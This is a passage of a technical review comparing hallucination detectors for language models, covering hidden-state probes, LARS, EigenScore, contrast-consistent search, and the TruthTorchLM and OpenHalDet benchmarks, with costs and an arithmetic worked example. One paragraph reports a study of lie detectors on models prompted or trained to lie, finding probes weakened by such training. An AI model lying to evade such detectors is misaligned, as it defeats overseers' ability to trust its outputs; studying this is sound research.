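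Running a probe takes almost no extra time because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, timed five probes on answers from Llama-2-7B. Each took less than 7 milliseconds, compared with more than 4 seconds to generate an answer. Storage is the larger burden during training. Saving all 32 layers for 96 tokens took about 25 megabytes per answer, whereas one layer at one token takes about 8 kilobytes. The extra data helped in their tests, where probes that could attend to individual layers and tokens beat simpler ones that averaged over them.

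### Which token to read

Most probes read the last token of an answer. However, a chat model may give its answer early in a reply and then add a remark that does not affect whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only the tokens that spell "Hartford" determine whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, call these the exact answer tokens. They used a language model to find them in each reply, then fitted linear probes at several positions.

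The table compares those probes with P(True) and scores based on logits, the raw numbers a model converts into token probabilities. All figures are AUROC, and both models are tuned to follow instructions.

| Detector | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, arithmetic | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
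| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), whole answer | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

For Mistral, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic. For Llama, the gain on TriviaQA was only 0.02, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

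The lowest logit also improved when Orgad and colleagues computed it over the exact answer alone. On arithmetic with Llama, it reached 0.89, much closer to the best probe's 0.95 than the score computed over the whole reply. Comparing a probe applied to the exact answer with a probability score computed over the whole reply would therefore overstate the value of hidden states.

The probe at the end of the question reads a hidden state from before the model has written anything, so it must be estimating whether this is the kind of question the model gets right. For Mistral on TriviaQA, that estimate beat the probe on the answer's last token, even though such a probe gives the same score to every answer the model might produce, right or wrong. To test whether a probe does more than estimate this, an evaluator can run it on several answers to the same question.

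Finding the exact answer usually takes an extra call to a language model, which adds more delay than the probe itself. Orgad and colleagues also left out refusals, which contain no exact answer.

### LARS: learning a score from token probabilities

A detector can also learn from labelled answers without reading hidden states. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) argue that hand-written formulas such as length normalisation and MARS miss patterns that a model could learn. For example, Llama-2-7B answered questions about dates and about people with similar accuracy, but gave the dates higher probabilities. A formula that treats all probabilities alike will assign too much confidence to the dates. Wording can also signal doubt, as "might" does in "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", even if the model gave every token a high probability.

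Their detector, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), is a version of RoBERTa, a text classifier with 125 million parameters. It reads the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by a code for its probability. The code shows which of several ranges the probability falls in, and they choose the ranges so that each contains the same number of tokens from the training data. RoBERTa represents each token by 768 numbers, so with eight ranges, each range would get a block of 96. The code for the third range would be a vector with the same positive value in positions 193 to 288 and zeros elsewhere. RoBERTa then outputs a single score, and training uses the same penalty as for a probe.

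Yaldiz and colleagues built the training data from the training questions of TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and GSM8K. They drew six answers per question, including the most probable one, and had GPT-3.5-turbo label them. They usually trained a separate LARS for each combination of model and dataset, so most of the published LARS results on TriviaQA and GSM8K come from a detector trained on the same kind of question, an advantage that perplexity and semantic entropy don't have.

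The table shows what each ingredient contributes for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA.

| Score for a single answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.697 |
| MARS | 0.751 |
| Trained on probabilities only | 0.721 |
| Trained on question and answer text only | 0.750 |
| LARS, trained on both | 0.851 |

The version trained on text alone matched MARS without any information about how certain Llama was. It may have learned which kinds of question Llama gets wrong, or used facts that RoBERTa learned in its own training. Either way, the baseline for judging LARS here is about 0.75, and the probabilities add 0.10. Semantic entropy with LARS as its scoring function scored 0.849, so the five samples it requires added nothing.

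About 1,000 labelled questions were enough for LARS to beat the best formula on TriviaQA. LARS needs token probabilities but not model weights, so it can run on some closed models. However, it uses RoBERTa, which accepts only a limited length of text, and this could be a problem for long worked solutions.

The paper also reports that LARS scored 0.872 and SAPLMA 0.736 with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. When Yaldiz and colleagues later tested their toolkit on the same dataset with a Llama 3 model of the same size, LARS scored 0.861 and SAPLMA 0.850. The gap shrank almost entirely because SAPLMA scored higher. A probe's score depends heavily on choices such as the layer, the token and the amount of training data, so a low SAPLMA score in one paper may reflect a weak implementation.

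### White-box methods without correctness labels

Labels take work to collect and may not suit the next task, so several methods try to detect falsehood from a model's internal states without using labels. Each relies on an assumption about how falsehood appears in those states.

**EigenScore** assumes that a model's hidden states vary more between sampled answers when it is making something up. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, draw ten answers and take the hidden state of each one's last token at the middle layer. From these they compute a table of covariances, which records how strongly the vectors of each pair of answers vary together. With λ₁ to λ_K for the eigenvalues of that table, after adding 0.001 to its diagonal, and K for the number of answers:

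EigenScore = (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_K) / K

Suppose two answers have vectors that are centred and scaled to length 1. If the vectors are unrelated, the eigenvalues are both about 1 and the score is about 0. If their similarity is 0.9, the eigenvalues are about 1.9 and 0.1, and the score is −0.83. If they are identical, the score is −3.1. A high EigenScore therefore means a low truth score. The calculation resembles kernel language entropy but needs no second model to compare meanings.

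Like other sampling methods, EigenScore misses errors that a model repeats. Chen and colleagues try to correct this with feature clipping. They suspect that extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer cause overconfident answers, so they clip the highest and lowest 0.2% while the model generates. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests.

**Attention scores** can be computed from a single answer. A model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that takes the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself and averages over tokens. The method assumes that these weights differ between true and false answers. In the toolkit tests by Yaldiz and colleagues with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.523 on TriviaQA and 0.503 on GSM8K, hardly better than guessing,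 but 0.644 on claims from biographies.

**Contrast-consistent search (CCS)**, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that a model represents a statement and its negation as having opposite truth values. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1. With p₊ and p₋ for the two probabilities, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, write the penalty for a pair as:

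penalty = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would add a penalty of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16, and 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001, so training pushes the scores to the extremes however uncertain the model really is. The penalty also stays almost the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so someone has to supply at least a few labels, or another clue, to tell whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%, but only 62% with GPT-J, the one model they tested that has the same basic design as today's chat models.

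**HaloScope** (2024) starts with a large set of unlabelled answers, some true and some false. It finds the directions along which their hidden states vary most, uses each answer's position along them to guess whether it is a hallucination, and trains a classifier on the guesses. This assumes that truth is one of the main ways the answers differ. If they vary more by topic or length, the classifier will learn the wrong distinction.

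**MIND** learns from examples of errors but needs no human labels. Weihang Su and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia articles off just before a name or other entity and had a model continue the text. They labelled the continuation true if the model wrote the entity that came next in the article, and false otherwise. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. The method assumes that a model's hidden states look much the same when it gets a Wikipedia passage wrong as when it gives a user a false answer.

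Li and colleagues ran four of these methods alongside SAPLMA and perplexity. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
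| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The two detectors that learn from examples of error did best on every model. The other three white-box methods did worse than perplexity, which needs no training or access to hidden states. Probes that learn to predict semantic entropy from one answer were less consistent, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced EigenScore, reported much better results, such as 0.80 with LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text. Labels probably explain part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap and sentence similarity, and EigenScore lost much of its lead when Janiak and colleagues switched to a judge model. The settings also differed, as Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, while Li and colleagues sampled five at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues found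 that accuracy improved with up to 15 samples and fell at temperatures above 1. They also found that reading the last token at the middle layer worked better than averaging hidden states over the whole answer, which Li and colleagues did by default. The three low scores are therefore good reason to be cautious about using these methods off the shelf, but weaker evidence of how well they could work with careful tuning.

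### Do probes detect truth?

A probe trained on labelled statements may learn any property that separates the true examples from the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this with negation. They rebuilt SAPLMA for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, training ten probes for each setting and keeping the best. They then turned statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

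| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other topics | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negated facts | other topics | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negated facts | all topics and negated company statements | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Companies | other topics | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Negated company statements | other topics | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
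| Negated company statements | all topics and negated facts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The probes did worse than guessing in five of the six tests where they had seen few negations in training. They improved only modestly after training on the original facts and on negated statements from another topic. It is less clear what they had learned. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since it would misjudge the negation of every fact it had judged correctly. A probe that called every negated statement false would get about 50%. The actual figures of 37% to 41% fall between the two.

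Azaria and Mitchell's examples could not have exposed the problem with negation. They print SAPLMA's scores for 17 statements, and only two are negated: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". SAPLMA correctly gave both low scores, but a probe that rejects every negated sentence would do the same.

CCS failed more obviously. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on facts and their negations, and it reached a very low penalty but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, it gave positive statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. The probe had learned to spot negation, which minimises the penalty because each pair contains exactly one negated sentence. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the hidden states of the two groups separately, but that did not work here.

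*Truth is Universal*, a reply to these tests, gives a geometric explanation. It finds two relevant directions in a model's hidden states. The first separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain a negation. The second also separates them, but the sides swap for negated statements. Suppose true statements score +1 on the first direction and false ones −1. On the second, true statements score +2 and false ones −2, with the signs reversed for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without negation can separate them by adding the two scores, which gives +3 for true and −3 for false. For negated statements, the same sum gives −1 for true and +1 for false, so the probe gets them backwards. Training on both kinds of statement stops the probe from relying on the second direction. A classifier built this way distinguished simple true statements from false ones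 with 94% accuracy.

This answers the negation result, and Levinstein and Herrmann had already accepted that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. Their wider objection is that negation is only one of many possible confusions. An evaluator can label only statements whose truth is clear, and most of those are also widely believed, easy to look up and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe could track any of these properties and still pass the test. The objection also applies to CCS, even though it uses no labels. The probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, so that property satisfies the penalty as well as truth does.

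*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports the wider objection. It tested SAPLMA and other probes on statements that had been rewritten without changing whether they were true, using the layer that had worked best on the originals. The probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the rewritten statements became less like the models' training text.

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that even an accurate probe would reveal what a model believes. They compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his views. This matters less for hallucination detection, because an operator needs accurate scores, not the model's beliefs. A probe that tracks what most people believe can be useful on trivia, where common belief is mostly right,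 but it would fail on popular misconceptions, as sampling does.

*Did You Lie?* tested two probes and two other lie detectors on models that had been prompted or trained to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts caused the lying, but both probes and a detector based on token probabilities became much worse when training caused it. A model that lies has the correct information, unlike one that makes an ordinary error, so these results don't directly measure hallucination detection. However, they show that further training can change a model enough to make a probe much less reliable, so an operator should retest a probe after every update to the model it reads.

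## How the methods rank on factual questions, arithmetic and biographies

Ranking detectors from different families requires running them on the same answers with the same labels. Two large studies did this, each with 16 detectors. Yaldiz and colleagues tested them on trivia, arithmetic and biographies in July 2025, using their toolkit TruthTorchLM. Li and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks in June 2026, in their benchmark OpenHalDet. In both studies, some of the detectors trained on labelled answers did best or close to best on short questions. The ranking of the other detectors depends heavily on the task and the model that wrote the answers.

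### The TruthTorchLM comparison

Yaldiz and colleagues had the open-weight Llama-3-8B and the closed-weight GPT-4o-mini each answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 1,000 GSM8K problems, and write biographies of 50 people. They split the biographies into 1,764 claims for Llama and 1,290 for GPT-4o-mini, each with its own truth score. A judge model labelled the short answers by comparing them with reference answers, and a procedure called SAFE labelled the claims using Google searches.

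The table shows AUROC for nine of the 16 detectors. Only LARS and SAPLMA learn from labelled answers. SAPLMA can't run on GPT-4o-mini because it needs access to the model's hidden states.

| Detector | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT | Biographies, Llama | Biographies, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.840 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | – | 0.815 | – | 0.651 | – |
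| SAR | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.703 | 0.754 | 0.695 | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| Self-detection | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.556 | 0.736 | 0.687 | 0.671 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| Multi-model collaboration | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.933 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

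None of the other seven detectors led on any task.

### How the order changes between tasks

On TriviaQA, training on labels helped more with Llama than with GPT-4o-mini. LARS, a trained detector, beat the best untrained one by 0.05 with Llama but by less than 0.02 with GPT-4o-mini, where verbalised confidence and SAR did almost as well.

On arithmetic with Llama, the trained detectors still scored highest, but self-detection fell from 0.780 to 0.556 and verbalised confidence from 0.759 to 0.579. LARS, SAR and MARS, which all weight token probabilities, fell by less than 0.04 each. Semantic entropy fell by 0.10, probably because its clustering works better on short answers than on worked solutions.

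With GPT-4o-mini, the detectors that ask a model to examine a finished answer did better on arithmetic than on trivia questions. P(True) rose from 0.772 to 0.833, cross-examination from 0.718 to 0.768, and multi-model collaboration from 0.778 to 0.933. This is probably because a model can check a sum by working it out again, but can check a trivia answer only if it knows the fact. With Llama, P(True) and cross-examination both got worse on arithmetic, and the model may have been too weak at it to benefit. The paper doesn't name the collaborating models, so part of the 0.933 could come from a model that is better at arithmetic than GPT-4o-mini.

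Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation between detectors' rankings on TriviaQA and GSM8K is 0.67 for the 15 detectors run on both tasks with Llama, and −0.31 for the 12 run on both with GPT-4o-mini. With only 12 detectors, −0.31 is hard to distinguish from no relationship, but the detectors that did well on trivia did not tend to do well on arithmetic with GPT-4o-mini.

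On biographies, every detector scored between 0.635 and 0.717. Verbalised confidence led for both models, while LARS fell to eighth of 15 with Llama and eleventh of 12 with GPT-4o-mini. Scores on this task were also low outside this toolkit. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) tested detectors on claims from biographies, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and includes AUROC figures of only 0.60 to 0.64. In that paper, though, a method based on repeated sampling did best.

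SAR had the highest average of the untrained detectors across all six columns, 0.753, though it did not lead in any of them. Eccentricity averaged 0.742, semantic entropy 0.735 and verbalised confidence 0.707. SAR is therefore a reasonable default for an operator who has no labels and expects a mixture of tasks.

PRR, which measures the accuracy gained by rejecting low-scored answers, sometimes ranks the methods differently from AUROC. On GPT-4o-mini's biographies, self-detection has a higher AUROC than MARS (0.671 to 0.655) but a lower PRR (0.313 to 0.405). Verbalised confidence still ranks first on these biographies, with a PRR of 0.514 compared with 0.447 for semantic entropy.

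### What the TruthTorchLM results cannot show

Yaldiz and colleagues give no error bars and don't report how many answers were wrong, so a reader can only estimate the uncertainty. If 350 of the 1,000 TriviaQA answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.016. Five untrained detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.81 with Llama, and a different set of 1,000 questions could easily change their order.

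GPT-4o-mini may have made few errors on GSM8K, which would make the scores there imprecise. If it made 100, the 95% interval would be about 0.90 to 0.97 for multi-model collaboration and 0.79 to 0.89 for LARS. Multi-model collaboration's lead is therefore probably real, but the gap between LARS (0.840) and P(True) (0.833) is too small to show that either is better.

The biography results are less certain than the number of claims suggests. Llama's 1,764 claims come from 50 biographies, about 35 per person, and a model that knows little about someone is likely to get many claims about them wrong. Statisticians estimate the effect of such clustering with this formula:

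effective sample size = number of claims / [1 + (claims per person − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how much more alike two claims about the same person are than two claims about different people. If it were 0.1, the 1,764 claims would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. With 30% of the claims false, the interval around an AUROC of 0.68 would then run from 0.62 to 0.74, which includes the scores of all 15 detectors. Differences between detectors are somewhat more certain, because all the detectors scored the same claims. Still, verbalised confidence's lead over eccentricity with Llama, 0.698 to 0.695, is too small to show which is better.

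Machines also made all the labels. In the example code that Yaldiz and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini both grades short answers and labels whether search results support a claim. If the experiment used the same setup, GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers. Reference answers reduce this problem on short questions. On biographies, a model that gives a false claim high confidence might also label it as supported on weak evidence, which would raise the score of verbalised confidence. This can't fully explain why verbalised confidence came first, because it also came first with Llama.

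The paper doesn't say what data LARS and SAPLMA were trained on either. If both were trained on trivia and arithmetic, their lower scores on biographies might mean they transfer poorly to new tasks. But nearly every detector scored lower on biographies, including those that need no training. Testing transfer would require training a detector on one known task, then comparing its scores on a new task with those of a version trained on the new task.

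### OpenHalDet: more tasks and newer open-weight models

Li and colleagues used 17 datasets. Eight are for question answering and two, GSM8K and SVAMP, are for arithmetic. The rest cover summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, scientific reasoning, code, tool use and multilingual questions. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All detectors scored the same responses, and those that need repeated answers used the same five samples.

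Each dataset was split into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. The supervised detectors were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset they were tested on. So was MIND, although its original version creates its own training labels from Wikipedia. The high scores of SAPLMA and MIND therefore show how well a probe can perform when an operator has labelled answers to the same kind of question.

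The table shows mean AUROC over the four models, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. SelfCheckGPT here is the version that uses an entailment model to look for contradictions between answers.

| Detector | Eight question-answering datasets | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.87 (0.83–0.92) | 0.77 (0.60–0.83) |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.76 (0.71–0.79) |
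| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.82 (0.76–0.88) | 0.74 (0.64–0.81) |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.82 (0.76–0.91) | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.86 (0.83–0.92) | 0.71 (0.54–0.83) |
| SAR | 0.65 | 0.76 (0.73–0.83) | 0.72 (0.67–0.75) |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.64 | 0.70 (0.58–0.83) | 0.56 (0.50–0.63) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.73 (0.71–0.79) | 0.53 (0.50–0.55) |
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.75 (0.73–0.80) | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) |

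The trained probes lead on average, as in the TruthTorchLM comparison, but not for every dataset and model. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT, which needs only text and no labels, scored 0.920, while SAPLMA scored 0.917. On GSM8K with Qwen3-14B, SAPLMA scored only 0.60, while perplexity scored 0.74.

### Access to the model or access to labels?

When all the detectors at each access level are averaged, the level of access seems to make almost no difference. The first three columns below give these averages over the 17 datasets, and the last two give the best individual detector trained on correctness labels and the best one not trained on them.

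| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Best without labels | Best with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 (perplexity) | 0.78 (SAPLMA) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 (SelfCheckGPT, word similarity) | 0.75 (MIND) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 (P(True)) | 0.76 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 (P(True)) | 0.76 (MIND) |

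Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model makes better detection possible but does not guarantee it. The white-box averages are low because they include weak methods such as CCS alongside SAPLMA and MIND.

However, the highest-scoring detectors were also all trained on correctness labels. EigenScore, which reads hidden states but doesn't train on labels, had a lower average score than perplexity for all four models. OpenHalDet includes no grey-box detector trained on labels, so its results can't separate the value of hidden states from that of labels. In the TruthTorchLM comparison, LARS, which learns from labels using only text and token probabilities, scored slightly above SAPLMA on all three tasks with Llama. This suggests that labels may matter more than hidden states. If so, an operator of a closed-weight model that returns token probabilities could still get much of the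 benefit of the best detectors.

### Problems in the OpenHalDet figures

Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's scores. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.45, for example, raises it to 0.55. As a result, none of the published figures is below 0.50, and a useless detector will usually score above 0.50. This effect matters most when the test set has few errors. An operator without labels can't tell whether a detector's scores need reversing.

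Some test sets are very small. With Qwen3-14B on SVAMP, P(True) scored 0.9985 and three other detectors scored above 0.96. All the scores in that column except verbalised confidence's are multiples of 1/675, which fits a test set of 135 right answers and 5 wrong ones. On such a set, a detector that scored answers at random would average about 0.61 once the better direction was chosen. SVAMP makes up half of the benchmark's mathematics average, so the GSM8K figures are a better guide to arithmetic. The HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B also appear to come from only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers, which could mean eight of each.

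Two sets of results also look duplicated:

- With Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. The code for this detector falls back on the token probabilities of the single answer when the samples have none, which produces the same ranking as perplexity. It probably did so here.
- HaloScope has identical scores, to the second decimal of a percentage, for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on nine datasets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce that by chance, so one set of results may have overwritten the other.

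Neither problem affects the detectors in the tables above individually, though both slightly affect the averages by access level.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper gives 95% intervals on seven datasets. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, the intervals for MIND (0.846 to 0.876) and SelfCheckGPT (0.829 to 0.863) overlap, so even a large test set leaves some doubt about which is better. On SVAMP, with only 140 test answers, SAPLMA's interval is wider, at 0.60 to 0.82. These intervals account for the choice of test answers, but not for the variation from retraining the probe or drawing new samples.

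### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 questions from each of four datasets (ARC-Challenge, CoQA, GSM8K and MBPP), using Llama-3.2-3B on one H800 graphics processor. The table shows average times. Its AUROC column averages the full test results on the same datasets, because each timing run left only about 20 answers for testing. SAR, for example, had an AUROC of 0.85 in the timing runs but 0.70 in the full tests.

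| Detector | Extra tokens generated per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
| Verbalised confidence | 3 | 10.9 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 68 | 174 | 0.66 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 224 | 435 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 224 | 441 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 444 | 0.58 |

Length-normalised entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity and scored about 0.03 higher. Nearly all of that time went on generating five extra answers, so a system that already samples several answers would need far less extra time. SAPLMA was as fast as perplexity and scored higher, but its time doesn't include labelling the answers it was trained on.

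P(True) seems to use more computation here than it needs to. The model was told to put its grade at the end of its response and wrote 68 tokens on average. The original method needs only the next token's probability, so it requires almost no generation.

The paper reports some running times inconsistently. It lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, even though SAR needs the same five samples as semantic entropy. That figure must leave out the time to generate the samples, so SAR probably takes close to 440 seconds in total.

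### Why the studies differ on verbalised confidence

Yaldiz and colleagues found that verbalised confidence was the best untrained detector on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini and the best of all detectors on biographies. Li and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is poorly aligned with truth, and it averaged only 0.58 to 0.64 over their 17 datasets. The two studies' results are closer when the tasks are the same.

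| Model | Study | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yaldiz and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yaldiz and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Li and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Li and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Li and colleagues | 0.80 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | Li and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.60 |

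Both studies found that stated confidence worked much better on trivia than on arithmetic. On TriviaQA, it scored between 0.74 and 0.83 for the Llama models in both studies. Its low averages in OpenHalDet come partly from the Qwen models and partly from tasks that the other study didn't include, such as summarisation, where stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.56.

The Qwen models may really be worse at judging their confidence, but the prompt could also be responsible. Li and colleagues showed the model its answer in a separate call, told it to act as a strict evaluator, and asked for a single number between 0 and 1. If they couldn't find a number in the reply, they recorded 0.5. Qwen3-8B's AUROC on GSM8K is exactly 0.5000, the value a detector gets when every answer has the same score. The model may have given the same score every time, or most of its replies may have had no readable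 number. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* found that the reliability of such scores depends strongly on how the model is asked, so testing the Qwen models with several prompts would help show which explanation is right.

Differences in labelling are a less likely explanation. Both studies used a judge model to compare short answers with references, but Li and colleagues excluded refusals, while Yaldiz and colleagues labelled every answer right or wrong. Counting refusals as errors could help verbalised confidence, because a model that declines to answer may also state low confidence. But Llama-3.1-8B scored higher without refusals than Llama-3-8B did in the other study, so the treatment of refusals can't explain the lower scores in OpenHalDet.

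OpenHalDet can't confirm or contradict the biography result, because it labels whole responses instead of individual claims. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends on how a benchmark obtains its answers, which errors it counts and how much text each label covers. The two studies differ on all three, so their averages don't belong in a single ranking.

Stated confidence may become more useful in larger models. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues tested with all three sizes of Llama, the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 with 3 billion parameters to 0.68 with 8 billion and 0.71 with 70 billion. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.70 with the 8-billion model to 0.64 with the 70-billion one. Even when a method ranks answers well, its threshold can be hard to set. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds for Llama-3-8B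 using other TriviaQA questions, and the share of errors that stated confidence caught differed from the target by 17 percentage points on average, the largest gap among their 19 detectors.

Neither main study includes a frontier model from 2026. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares 13 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, but leaves out verbalised confidence. For two of its 28 combinations of dataset and model, all the answers had the same label, so AUROC was undefined. Repeating these comparisons on stronger models will require questions hard enough to produce errors.

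## Detecting errors in arithmetic

An arithmetic word problem has one exact answer, which a model usually reaches through several steps. If the model misreads the problem, chooses the wrong plan, or makes a calculation error, the final number will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Unlike a trivia answer, the result can be checked by redoing the calculation.

### A worked example

Yaldiz and colleagues include a GSM8K problem in which Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. She has read 12 + 24 = 36 pages, so 84 remain and she should read 42 tomorrow.

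Suppose a model calculates 36, then writes "120 − 36 = 74" and "74 / 2 = 37", where the only mistake is writing 74 instead of 84.

A sampling detector compares the model's answer, such as 37, with the answers from other runs on the same question. If six of ten samples end in 42, three in 37 and one in 48, the entropy over the final numbers is 0.90 nats. This indicates some uncertainty about the question, but it is the same whichever answer the model returned. The share of samples that agree with the returned answer is more useful here because it is 0.3 for 37 and 0.6 for 42. Neither score would detect an error that all ten samples share.

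A probability detector uses the token probabilities from this one solution. Suppose the solution has 60 tokens, and the model gave the first digit of 74 a probability of 0.4 and every other token 0.99. The length-normalised score is then 0.975, compared with 0.990 for a solution without any doubtful token, and ordinary variation in wording could easily hide that gap. Scoring only the exact answer tokens, which helped in the tests by Orgad and colleagues, would work less well here because the model gives 37 a high probability as half of 74. The lowest token probability in the solution does identify the error.

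A short program can check the arithmetic by recalculating the left-hand side of each equation, in this case finding that 120 − 36 is 84. This requires no samples or probabilities. Unlike the entropy or the average probability, it also shows which equation is wrong.

### Comparing final numbers or whole solutions

The sampling detector in the example compared only final numbers. A program can do this by testing them for equality after removing currency signs, commas and units, so that "$5,250" and "5250" match.

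Semantic entropy normally compares full answers by having a model judge whether each one entails the other. This works for short replies but not for a page of working. To find how many pages Julie has read, one solution might double 12 and add 12, while another multiplies 12 by three. Both go on to reach the final answer, 42, but neither contains everything in the other, so a strict entailment test can put them in different clusters. If the test put each of ten correct solutions in its own cluster, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the same as if all ten had reached different answers.

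The opposite mistake is also possible. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelfCheck-Eval* that two solutions can look alike because they share most of their reasoning, yet end in different numbers.

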